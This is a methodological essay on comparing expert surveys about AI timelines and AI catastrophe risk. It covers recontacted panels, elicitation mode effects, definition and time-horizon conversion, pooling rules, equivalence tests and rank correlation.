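Surveying the same people again removes *R*. If the wording and mode are also unchanged, only elapsed time and noise can explain a difference. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) believed that their survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, was the first survey of AI forecasts to recontact earlier respondents. Its forecast dates are now mainly of historical interest, but it combined a new sample with a recontacted one, which few other studies of AI opinion have done.

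The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, had 352 respondents who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In the autumn of 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 again. They received 84 responses (24%) and could match 49 to usable answers from 2016. They also wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same conferences. Of these, 524 responded (20%), and 289 gave usable forecasts on the main question. A technical error had left some questions off the forms for part of the new sample, so those people completed a corrected version in March 2020.

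The recontacted researchers received the 2016 definition, under which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The new respondents received a revised one. It required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. These are the dates at which each combined forecast reached 50%:

| Group | Definition | Answers from 2016 | Answers from 2019 |
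|---|---|---|---|
| All 2016 respondents | 2016 | 2058 | – |
| New respondents | revised | – | 2060 |
| The 49 recontacted | 2016 | 2062 | 2076 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that opinion had been stable. The forecasts of the two full samples differed by two years, which was not statistically significant. The recontacted group's forecast shifted by 14 years, but this was not significant either, and the researchers attributed the lack of significance to the group's small size.

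The two-year difference combines the effects of different people, a different definition, the three years between surveys, and noise. Based on the recontacted group, the passage of time moved the date an estimated 14 years later. If that estimate is right, the new people and the new definition together moved the date 12 years earlier and hid a real change of opinion. With 49 people, this explanation is no better supported than no change of opinion, but the design cannot rule it out.

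The revised definition could have made the forecast dates earlier, because it required machines to do 90% of tasks rather than all of them and dropped the condition that they be cheaper. It could also have made the dates later, because it left out the 2016 instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. In 2019 the new respondents' date was 16 years earlier than the recontacted group's, and nobody can say how much of the gap came from the different people and how much from the different definition. Zhang and colleagues could have found out by giving the 2016 definition to a random half of the new sample, which would have left about 145 forecasts in each half.

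Another question in the same survey was closer to a true linking question. In both 2016 and 2019, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes of such machines for humanity, from extremely good (scored 2) to extremely bad (scored −2). The expected score was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, not a significant difference (*p* = 0.08). The recontacted and new respondents had again seen different definitions, but a regression found no significant difference between their scores. This makes it more plausible that the change of definition had little effect on this comparison, though the panel was too small to be certain.

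Zhang and colleagues changed the wording of the 18 milestones they repeated from the 2016 survey. The 2016 question asked when a leading laboratory could achieve the milestone within a year if it chose to. The 2019 question asked when someone would have achieved it and made it public, which cannot happen sooner. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that an earlier date would therefore mean respondents' beliefs had changed, whereas a later date could come from the wording. The date moved earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones. For writing a novel that makes the *New York Times* bestseller list, it moved from 2059 to 2034.

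This reasoning is useful whenever a team cannot keep an old question but can make the new one strictly harder. However, it only guards against differences caused by changing the question. The 2019 respondents were different people, and those who received fixed years gave probabilities for 1, 5 and 10 years ahead, whereas the 2016 form had used 10, 20 and 50. The shorter horizons could themselves have led to earlier forecasts. The statistical tests also conflicted. For the milestones taken together, one measure of the distance between the two samples' forecasts was significant at the 1% level and another was not.

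Recontacting the same people partly makes up for small numbers because it measures change more precisely. If the same person's two answers have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average change among *n* people is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*, compared with 2σ²/*n* for two separate samples of that size. Among US households that answered the same question about financial risk in 2007 and 2009, the correlation between answers was 0.47. If AI forecasts were equally stable, recontacting 49 researchers would give about as much precision as surveying two separate samples of 92 each.

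Surveying the same people again is difficult in practice. The first team must have kept names with answers, which an anonymous survey rules out, and most people will not reply. Zhang and colleagues got answers from 49 people, one in seven of the original respondents. Those who reply may also differ from those who don't. Among the people recontacted, 14% of those who answered had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not, and researchers educated in Asia tended to give earlier dates. That may be why the 49 had already given a slightly later date than the full sample in 2016. Comparing each person's two answers cancels out a constant difference of this sort, but not the bias that arises if people who have changed their minds are more or less willing to answer again.

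### Recruiting some of the earlier type of expert

When the original respondents can't be contacted, a team can recruit a few new people under the first survey's recruitment rules, in addition to its new group. If both groups answer the same questions in the same weeks, the difference between their answers estimates *R* without any effect from time or wording.

AI Impacts widened its 2023 survey from two publication venues to six, so a change in opinion from the year before could have come from the four new venues. AI Impacts could check this because 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at the original two. Grace and colleagues found that these respondents' opinions closely resembled those of the full sample, so widening the sample explains little of the change between those surveys.

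A team that surveys underwriters instead of AI researchers would have to pay for its comparison group separately. AI Impacts mentions paying about 2,000 people $50 each, roughly $100,000 in total, to keep the response rate up. Even with payment, 15% of those it contacted took part in 2023.

Two surveys can follow the same recruitment rule and still reach different kinds of people. For the fourth survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at such venues. A rule that reached many of these people in 2016 may therefore miss them now, and the resulting change in answers would look like a change of opinion.

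The mix of people who accept the invitation can also shift. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field, while critics of AI Impacts suspect that people worried about AI are more likely to take part. AI Impacts tested the second suspicion by looking only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. AI Impacts also found that women took part at about 66% of the average rate and people with a first degree from Asia at 84%. A second team can make such checks across both surveys only if it repeats the first survey's background questions as well as its risk questions.

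### Interviews, online forms and the width of the answers

Most of these examples concern central estimates. Many elicitations also ask how uncertain each expert is, and the survey mode can affect those answers a good deal. Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini (2017), in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts’ Confidence*, pooled 16 elicitations with 169 experts on what five energy technologies would cost in 2030. The studies were not designed to be compared, and some researchers interviewed their experts in person while others used the post or the internet. The experts came from universities, companies and public bodies in the United States and Europe.

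Each expert gave a best case (the 10th percentile of cost), a median and a worst case (the 90th percentile). Nemet and colleagues measured uncertainty as the worst case minus the best case, divided by the median. For an expert who answered 6, 10 and 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, this is (16 − 6)/10, or 1. They used regression to estimate how this measure varied with the mode, the expert's background and the level of public research funding that the question assumed.

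Experts interviewed in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by post, with the other variables held constant. The extra width came mostly from lower best-case estimates. Interviewers seem to have prompted experts to think of technical successes more than of obstacles. If a second team replaced interviews with a web form, it could match the earlier medians and still find narrower ranges, which would not show that experts had become more certain.

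Even this result does not isolate *M* completely. Nemet and colleagues point out that experts willing to spend time on an interview may already take a broader view of what could happen. In that case, part of the 33% belongs to *R*. Regression can adjust only for characteristics that someone recorded, and with 16 studies, several features coincide. For example, Nemet and colleagues could not separate out the effect of a study's year because in some cases it coincided with other design features. They suggest an experiment as the next step. Randomly assigning willing experts to an interview or a form would separate *M* from *R*, but it would require travel and many hours of interviewing.

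The effects of expert selection were less consistent. Across all technologies, academics gave ranges about 12% wider than people in industry, mostly because of the nuclear experts, and European experts gave ranges 12% narrower than Americans, mostly because of the biofuel experts. Academics were more optimistic than industry about the best case for nuclear power and carbon capture, but more pessimistic for biofuels. *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions* (Verdolini, Diaz Anadon and colleagues, 2015), a separate analysis of solar power, found that neither employer nor nationality affected central estimates, but that European experts gave wider ranges in some specifications. A team therefore cannot take the effect of academic employment, for example, from one technology and subtract it from the results of a survey about another. It has to include both academics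 and people in industry in its own survey.

Feedback between rounds is easier to handle. If the first study was a Delphi and the second is a single questionnaire, the new team can compare the questionnaire answers with the Delphi panel's first-round answers, if the first team kept them. Otherwise, it can show a random half of its respondents a summary of the group's answers and ask again. This requires another round, and some respondents will drop out. It also measures how much feedback changes the new group's answers, which may differ from how much it changed the old panel's.

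### Hiding the earlier results and fixing the criterion

Respondents who know the earlier result may anchor on it. The two surveys can then agree because the second group had read about the first survey's results, and none of the comparisons described so far would reveal this. The team can leave the earlier figures out of the invitation and questionnaire, and ask at the end whether respondents had seen them.

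Famous results are hard to hide from respondents. AI Impacts describes its topic vaguely in invitations, as the future of AI progress, but links to its past surveys. It argues that the linked pages do not emphasise extinction, an emphasis that could influence who takes part. A respondent who follows the link can still see what earlier researchers said about dates. AI Impacts also reports that the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed research paper of 2017, so many later respondents had probably heard of it. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes the questions and forecasts of its monthly panel, and the panelists can read them before the next round. Holding back such results until a second survey is complete would protect that survey's independence, but would delay information that other people want.

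Fixing the criterion of agreement in advance stops the team from choosing a test that gives the result it wanted once the answers are in, though it does not isolate any term in the sum. Zhang and colleagues registered an analysis plan and reported one departure from it. They had planned to average the respondents' probabilities for each year, but instead took the medians of the parameters of the curves fitted to each person's answers, because there was evidence that this gave more accurate forecasts. They also ran the planned method, and the 50% date for 2019 hardly changed.

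Small choices in how answers are combined can change the result by more than the difference being tested. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers with their new method and obtained 2058, whereas Grace and colleagues averaged the distributions and obtained 2061. That three-year gap is larger than the two-year difference between Zhang and colleagues' full samples. A plan should therefore name the method of combining answers, apply it to both surveys, and state the equivalence margin. Without a margin, a shift of two years and a shift of 14 can both be reported as no significant difference.

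### What a limited budget can separate

Suppose the team in the first example can afford to survey 200 underwriters and 40 AI experts, and that individual answers in each group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the team splits the wording at random in both groups, it can estimate the effect of the new wording on underwriters to within about 5.5 points at 95% confidence, and the average difference between experts and underwriters to within about 7 points. But it can estimate the interaction, or how differently the wording affects the two groups, only to within about 14 points, which is more than the 12% that the 200 experts gave in the first survey.

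If the team mainly wants to know whether changing the respondents matters, it does better to give all 40 experts the old wording. It can then compare them with the first survey to estimate, to within about 7 points, how opinion among such experts has moved. It can estimate the effect of the respondents about as precisely by comparing the experts with the 100 underwriters who also received the old wording. The team cannot estimate the interaction with this design, but it could not have measured that well anyway. It can also calculate, before sending any invitations, that 40 experts are too few to detect a difference of three points.

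## Matching definitions, time horizons and averages

A linking question helps only if the team planned the comparison before writing its questionnaire. Many comparisons are made later, when both sets of answers already exist and the questions differ. The team then has to convert one set into the terms of the other, or decide that it cannot. The two sets may differ in the event, the period, the list of risks or how the answers were averaged.

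The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues has all four problems. They acknowledge that their lower threshold for deaths makes it difficult to compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments. They also claim that their results agree with forecasting platforms within an order of magnitude, but they cite only one question on Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from its users.

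### The event

The experts in the Delphi study divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, each described for ten kinds of harm. The catastrophic level includes a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, a power failure across several countries, a total surveillance state and a permanent authoritarian regime. The average of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities therefore covers any harm at that level, not only a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that the descriptions may not be equally severe, and that some experts may have thought mainly of financial loss because it is easy to quantify.

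The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. The team raised it after a pilot with six experts, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The level below still ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls in neither level.

The Metaculus question they cite, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, has a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. Samotsvety (2024) is a closer match for deaths. Members of this forecasting group estimated the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten.

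| | Saeri and colleagues | Metaculus | Samotsvety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 1 million | At least 1,000 | More than 1 million in one year |
| Financial loss | More than $100 billion | At least $200 billion | Not counted |
| Other harm | Eight further kinds | Not counted | Not counted |
| Cause | Each of 24 AI risks | AI malfunction | AI |
| Period | Five years from September 2025 | Until the end of 2031 | Ten years from October 2024 |
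| Estimate | About 5% to 21.5% per risk | 25%, later 40% | 9.7% |

Sometimes every event that meets one survey's definition also meets the other's. The 2022 tournament's definition requires 800 million deaths and the Delphi study's requires more than a million, so a consistent forecaster must give the Delphi event at least as high a probability. The Delphi averages, all above 5%, exceed the tournament's figures for 2030. But this is a weak test, because the Delphi results could have failed it only by being extraordinarily low.

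The Metaculus event and the Delphi event overlap, but neither includes all of the other, so either could be more probable. A malfunction that kills 5,000 people counts only on Metaculus. If a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus that kills two million, that counts only in the Delphi study. According to *probability of ai caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the Metaculus question requires an AI system to behave unexpectedly and excludes harm that people ordered or caused by negligence.

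There is also no reliable way to adjust for different harm thresholds. In October 2025, Metaculus showed an 80% probability of a malfunction causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and 40% for one causing at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. The probability halved at the higher threshold, but two forecasts are too few to reliably estimate the probability at a threshold of a million deaths.

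The claim of agreement within an order of magnitude is nevertheless arithmetically correct. The Metaculus community estimate was 25% with 36 forecasters, and by October 2025, during the second Delphi round, it was 40% with 41 forecasters. The Delphi averages for individual risks differ from the first figure by at most a factor of five and from the second by at most a factor of eight. However, the claim would have been correct for almost any result, because every probability from 2.5% to 100% is within a factor of ten of 25%.

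### The period

Suppose a new panel gives a risk a 10% probability over five years, and an earlier panel gave a probability for 75 years. The usual conversion assumes a constant hazard, meaning that as long as the event has not happened, its chance in the coming year stays the same. If *p*(*t*) is the probability over *t* years, the probability over *T* years is then:

*p*(*T*) = 1 − (1 − *p*(*t*))^(*T*/*t*)

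A 10% chance of catastrophe over five years leaves a 90% chance of avoiding one. Seventy-five years contain 15 such periods, so the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in all of them is 0.9^15, or about 21%. The chance of at least one catastrophe over 75 years is therefore about 79%.

Most of that 79% comes from assuming that the probability stays at 10% in every five-year period. The panel's answer for the first five years is also consistent with other patterns. The 75-year probability remains 10% if the danger ends after those five years, is about 19% if the probability halves with each period, and is above 79% if the probability grows.

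A constant hazard is easier to defend for risks with a long record. Samotsvety count four sufficiently deadly natural pandemics in the last 100 years, take 4% as the annual probability and get 33.5% for a decade. Their forecasters still settled on 22%, listing antibiotics and the lessons of COVID among the reasons to go lower.

For AI, the 2022 tournament asked about several dates, which allows a check of the formula. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the medians for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity:

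| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 2100 figure converted from 2030 | 2100 figure converted from 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 3.4% | 13% |
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The last two columns apply the formula, with periods of 8, 28 and 78 years from late 2022. Using the 2030 estimates, it gives less than a third of the experts' figure for 2100 and about a twentieth of the superforecasters'. Using the 2050 estimates, it comes close for both groups. Both seem to have expected the danger to rise until some time before mid-century and then level off. A five-year estimate made now is therefore a poor basis for forecasting the century.

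Respondents may also give the time period less weight than the formula requires. Grace and colleagues asked one group of AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, with no time limit, and asked another group about the same outcome within 100 years. The median was 5% in both groups. Respondents may have expected nearly all the risk to fall within the century, or they may have largely ignored the time limit.

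The result also depends on whether a team converts before or after averaging. Suppose half of a panel answers 0% for five years and half answers 20%. The average is 10%, which converts to 79% over 75 years. Converting each answer first gives 0% for one half and about 96% for the other, which average to 48%. Converting first is better because it represents what each respondent's answer implies. It requires individual answers, which Saeri and colleagues have made public.

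Shorter conversions depend less on the assumption of a constant hazard. Halving the period of Samotsvety's forecast turns 9.7% over ten years into 5.0% over five. If the forecasters expected most of the danger late in the decade, their five-year figure would be lower. One of them put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40%, the chance of a million deaths in that case at 70%, and the chance of a million deaths otherwise at 20%. The overall chance is therefore 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%. This reasoning is consistent with a constant hazard only if superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any year.

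### The list of risks

Samotsvety's 5% covers every way AI might kill a million people, whereas the Delphi study's 21.5% covers only one of 24 risks. A fair comparison would require the probability that at least one of the 24 risks leads to a catastrophe, which Saeri and colleagues did not ask for.

Taken at face value, the Delphi study's figures imply a probability of 21.5% or more that at least one of the 24 risks occurs, since the total cannot be lower than the largest part. If the risks were independent, the total would be at least 89%, because 18 of them have a probability of at least 10% and the other six more than 5%. But the risks are probably correlated, and some overlap by definition. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The total could be about four times Samotsvety's figure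 or about 18 times, so we cannot tell from this closer match whether the two agree within an order of magnitude. Some of the difference must also come from the other kinds of harm that the Delphi study includes.

Matching individual risks is no easier. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. These are the five that most often drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern, with the nearest entries in the Delphi list, judging by the published definitions:

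| Scenario in the 2023 survey | Substantial or extreme concern | Nearest Delphi entries |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 86% | False information; loss of consensus reality; disinformation and influence |
| Manipulation of public opinion | 79% | Disinformation and influence |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools | 73% | Weapons and cyberattacks; dangerous capabilities |
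| Authoritarian rulers controlling their populations | 73% | Disinformation and influence; power centralization |
| Worse economic inequality | 71% | Inequality and unemployment; power centralization |

It would be a mistake to compare the two surveys' ranks for false information directly, despite the similar names. The Delphi entry "false information" covers only falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently. A deepfake made to sway an election falls under "disinformation and influence" instead.

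Dividing a topic into several entries can also lower its rank. When all 272 Delphi experts chose up to three top concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 22.1% disinformation and influence, and 21.6% loss of consensus reality. If the last two had been one entry, between 22.1% and 43.7% of the experts would have chosen it, depending on how many picked both, so it might have ranked first. A team with the individual answers can count the experts who picked both and merge the entries before comparing the ranking with one from a shorter list.

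A risk's rank can change when the question and the raters both change. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 8th among the top concerns but 20th by severity. All 272 people could choose it as a top concern, but only the 111 who claimed expertise in this risk rated its severity.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may be more salient, or that the experts may care about something the severity scale leaves out. The published ranks are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but a team could use the individual answers to look at the top concerns of the 111 alone. If overreliance still ranked 8th, the different question would be the more likely explanation. If it fell towards 20th, the more likely explanation would be the different raters.

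If underwriters in a second survey rate all 24 risks, their averages will include the opinions of people who know little about some of them, while the Delphi averages do not. The number of Delphi experts who rated each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so the Delphi ranking is based on the judgements of partly different panels.

### The average

Saeri and colleagues report means, the headline figure on Metaculus is a median, and Samotsvety combine forecasts in a third way. The choice of method can affect the result as much as the choice of respondents. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. If two teams received these same answers and one published the mean and the other the median, the first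 team's figure would be about three times the second's.

The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. If 90 people say 5% and 10 say 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. If those 10 people said 50% instead, the mean would fall to 9.5% but the median would still be 5%.

Even when two studies use the same kind of average, the gap between their results depends on whether it is the median or the mean. The audience that Kestin and Soares polled at Harvard had a median of about 50% and a mean of 50.5% before the talk. The audience's estimate was ten times the researchers' by the median, but about three times by the mean. The ratio of medians compares typical respondents, while the ratio of means also reflects the minority of researchers who were already very worried.

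No fixed factor converts a median into a mean. On the question about 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, Metaculus at one point showed a median of 75% and a mean of 64.1%. Most of the answers were high, and the low ones pulled the mean below the median.

Forecasting researchers often combine forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The method multiplies the odds from *n* forecasts, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result *o* back to a probability, *o*/(1 + *o*). *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as taking an ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds. On that scale, the step from 1% to 2% is about as large as the step from 10% to 18%, so very low forecasts influence the result much more than they influence the arithmetic mean of the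 probabilities.

Samotsvety publish their individual forecasts. For AI they are 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%, and for a third world war 10%, 10%, 40% and 12%. The three rules give these results:

| Rule | AI | Third world war |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.3% | 18% |
| Median | 13% | 11% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.7% | 15% |

AI is the greater danger by the median, but war is greater by the other two rules. A team should also check which rule an earlier study actually used. Samotsvety's entry for AI describes its 9.7% result as a geometric mean of probabilities, but that would be 8.7%, and 9.7% is the geometric mean of odds.

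To match the Delphi study's means, a team would convert each of the six AI forecasts to a five-year horizon and then take their mean, which is 9.5%. The Delphi average for dangerous capabilities is 2.3 times this figure but 4.3 times the 5.0% calculated earlier, so a good part of the apparent disagreement came from the averaging rule.

The averaging rules differ most for remote risks, where respondents may disagree by many orders of magnitude. Samotsvety's three forecasts for an alien invasion are 0.1%, 0.0001% and 0.00000025%, and their mean is about 240 times their geometric mean of odds. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, so anyone applying this rule to a large survey must first replace any zeros. If a seventh forecaster had answered 0% for AI, the result would be 5.2% with that zero replaced by 0.1%, or 2.0% with it replaced by 0.0001%.

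*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) works out when each pooling rule is correct. For example, the geometric mean of odds is exact when two forecasters report the same evidence. When comparing surveys, it is more important to apply the same rule to both sets of answers and to check whether the conclusion changes under another rule.

### When to compare only order or direction, and when to decline

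Even when two studies' probabilities cannot be matched, their rankings of the risks sometimes can. Converting every risk to a longer period with the constant-hazard formula leaves the order unchanged, but using a different severity threshold may change it. Hadshar reports that the tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons (4%) more likely than AI (2.13%) to kill over 10% of humanity by 2100, but thought AI (0.38%) more likely than nuclear weapons (0.074%) to cause extinction. Rankings are therefore comparable only when the two studies set similar thresholds and their lists of risks can be matched entry by entry.

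Even when two surveys match on definitions, time horizons and averages, small differences in rank mean little. The five risks that Saeri and colleagues report as most severe have average ratings between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point scale. Competitive dynamics ties for the highest rating but has only the fourth-highest probability of catastrophe among the five. Checking whether a later panel puts the same risks near the top is more useful than checking whether it puts them in the same order.

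The studies need less matching if only the direction in which precautions move the ratings is compared, because each study has its own baseline. Even the rating scales can differ. Comparing the size of the change is harder. Saeri and colleagues described the precautions in one sentence, to avoid suggesting numbers to the experts, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. With precautions, their experts' estimated probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by about ten percentage points. If the estimates of underwriters who had read a detailed bill fell by less, the difference could be due to the bill.

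A team should not compare levels when the converted range is so wide that almost any earlier answer would agree with it. It can check this before looking at the earlier result by running the conversion under every assumption it considers reasonable. For example, if 10% over five years could mean anything from 10% to more than 79% over 75 years, an earlier 75-year estimate of 40% neither supports nor contradicts the new result.

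If the second survey is still open, adding one question may solve the problem. The team could ask underwriters to estimate the chance that AI will directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. It could then compare their answers with Samotsvety's six forecasts, using the same rule for both and without converting the time period. If the team asked in late 2026, the two groups' estimates would still be two years apart.

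## Measuring agreement between the two surveys

Suppose two surveys asked the same question about a risk over the same period. In the earlier survey, 30 of 60 respondents (50%) put the probability at 10% or more. In the new one, 84 of 200 (42%) did. An ordinary significance test of the 8-point gap gives a *p*-value of about 0.28, well above the usual limit of 0.05. Many teams would report no significant difference and conclude that they had confirmed the earlier result.

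That conclusion does not follow, because the gap has a large standard error:

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 60 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 200) ≈ 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about −6 to 22 points. The surveys are too small to rule out either that the two populations hold the same view or that the share of worried people is 20 points higher in the earlier one.

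Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe the same mistake in a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Psychologists make the mistake too. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim was based on a non-significant result.

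### Testing for equivalence

Drug researchers developed a better test because they sometimes need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. They set an equivalence margin, assume the true difference is at least that large, and test whether they can reject this assumption in both directions. Lakens recommends this procedure, known as two one-sided tests, to psychologists.

With a margin of 10 points, the calculations for the two surveys are:

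- (8 + 10) / 7.3 ≈ 2.5, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.007. The team can reject the possibility that the new population's share is 10 or more points higher.
- (8 − 10) / 7.3 ≈ −0.3, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.39. The team cannot reject the possibility that the earlier population's share is 10 or more points higher.

Both tests have to succeed, so the team has not shown equivalence. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin gives the same result. The interval runs from about −4 to 20 points, well past the 10-point margin. It is a 90% interval rather than a 95% one because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end.

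A team that runs both the ordinary test and the equivalence test can get four combinations of results. The first three rows of this table are invented, and the last is the example above:

| Gap in points | 90% interval | 95% interval | Difference from zero | Equivalence within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 to 6 | −5 to 7 | Not shown | Shown |
| 4 | 2 to 6 | 1 to 7 | Shown | Shown |
| 16 | 8 to 24 | 6 to 26 | Shown | Not shown |
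| 8 | −4 to 20 | −6 to 22 | Not shown | Not shown |

In the second row, the two populations differ, but by too little to matter. Large surveys often produce this result, and a team that looked only at the significance test would report a disagreement. The third row does not establish a disagreement larger than the margin, because a true gap of 9 points would still fit the data. The whole interval would have to lie beyond the margin. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter by Lakens, calls a test of that condition a minimum effect test, and recommends the word "inconclusive" for results like the one in the last row.

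Collecting more data may not resolve an inconclusive result, because the new team can enlarge only its own survey. Even if it questioned a million people, the 60 earlier respondents would still contribute a standard error of 6.5 points. The 90% interval would then extend 10.6 points on either side of the gap, so no result could show equivalence within 10 points. When the earlier panel was small, a team should do this calculation before recruiting anyone. Two new surveys would need about 420 respondents each to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 points, even if the populations agreed exactly.

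### Justifying the margin

The best reason for a margin is usually a decision that depends on the answer, as with the city that would order the same buses for 2035 as for 2040. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which researchers compared the cost of mental training for drivers over 75 with the cost of accidents. They found that training all of them would be worthwhile if it reduced collisions by 25%, so that figure can serve as the smallest effect worth detecting.

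When a team has no particular decision in mind, it can find out what respondents regard as a small change. Anvari and Lakens asked people to rate their mood twice, several days apart, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who said afterwards that their mood had changed "a little", ratings had moved by an average of 0.26 points for positive feelings and 0.28 for negative ones. A team with a five-point severity scale could recontact some respondents, ask whether they had become slightly more or less worried, and see how far their ratings had moved. However, this method measures a change that one person notices, and a shift of the same size in a whole group's average could still matter to a government.

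Replication researchers sometimes use the psychologist Uri Simonsohn's "small telescopes" rule, which sets the margin at the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. If a larger study rules out an effect that big, the original study was probably too small to have found anything reliable. The rule suits claims about an effect, such as that precautions lower severity ratings, but it doesn't help decide whether 50% and 42% agree, because neither survey was designed to detect a difference from zero.

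As a last resort, Lakens suggests that researchers with no theory or decision to guide them use the smallest margin that their sample gives them a good chance of meeting. With 60 respondents in one survey and 200 in the other, the margin that they would have an 80% chance of meeting is about 21 points. A team using it would count any share from 29% to 71% as agreement with the earlier 50%. Few readers would accept a margin that wide, but publishing it at least shows them how little the comparison can establish.

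A margin in percentage points is also easier to interpret than one in standard deviations. A margin in standard deviations widens as respondents become more divided, which makes agreement easier to declare. If the margin is half a standard deviation, two surveys must agree within 10 points when their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, but only within 15 when it is 30. The summary should state the margin next to the conclusion, because "the two groups gave similar answers" could mean within 2 points or within 20.

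### Intervals for medians and for a repeat survey

Many risk surveys report medians, and there is no simple formula for the standard error of a median when the answers are very uneven. Researchers can use a bootstrap instead. A computer draws 60 answers at random from the 60 in the earlier survey, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. It does the same with the 200 new answers, subtracts one median from the other, and repeats the process thousands of times. Researchers then compare the interval containing the middle 90% of these differences with the margin.

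Respondents tend to give round numbers, so a small change in their answers can move the median a lot. If 31 of 60 people answer 5% and 29 answer 10%, the median is 5%. It is also 5% in about 55% of bootstrap samples, but it is 10% in about 35% and 7.5% in the rest. If two people switched from 5% to 10%, the median would double. When answers cluster like this, it is safer to compare the share of respondents above a threshold, as in the first example, or to publish the whole distribution.

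The bootstrap also assumes that respondents answered independently, so an interval calculated from the final-round answers of a Delphi study is likely to be too narrow.

Another common check is whether the new result falls inside the earlier study's confidence interval. In the example, that interval runs from 37% to 63% and includes the new result of 42%. But the interval describes uncertainty about the population and doesn't account for sampling error in the new survey. If two surveys of equal size sample the same population, the second result lands inside the first one's 95% interval only about 83% of the time.

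The correct range for a repeat survey is a prediction interval, which includes both sources of noise. For an earlier share *p* from *n* people and a new sample of *m* people, it is approximately:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*)

The earlier result of 50% gives a range of 36% to 64% for a new sample of 200. For a new panel of nine, the range is 15% to 85%, so hardly any answer from nine people would be surprising. Calculating the range before the survey shows which results could count against the earlier study. A result inside the range is still weak evidence of agreement, as is a non-significant difference, because a small earlier study gives a range so wide that the study is hard to contradict.

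### Comparing rankings

When two surveys rank the same risks, researchers usually compare the orders with Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a risk's two ranks and *n* is the number of risks, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 on average when they are unrelated. In this invented case, each neighbouring pair of risks swaps places:

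| Risk | Earlier average | Earlier rank | New average | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 1 | 10% | 2 |
| B | 22% | 2 | 11% | 1 |
| C | 20% | 3 | 8% | 4 |
| D | 18% | 4 | 9% | 3 |
| E | 16% | 5 | 6% | 6 |
| F | 14% | 6 | 7% | 5 |
| G | 12% | 7 | 4% | 8 |
| H | 10% | 8 | 5% | 7 |

Every rank changes by one, so Σ*d*² is 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48/504, or 0.90. Two random orders of eight risks would match this closely about once in 440 attempts. But every average fell by at least half, and the number at 10% or higher dropped from all eight to two.

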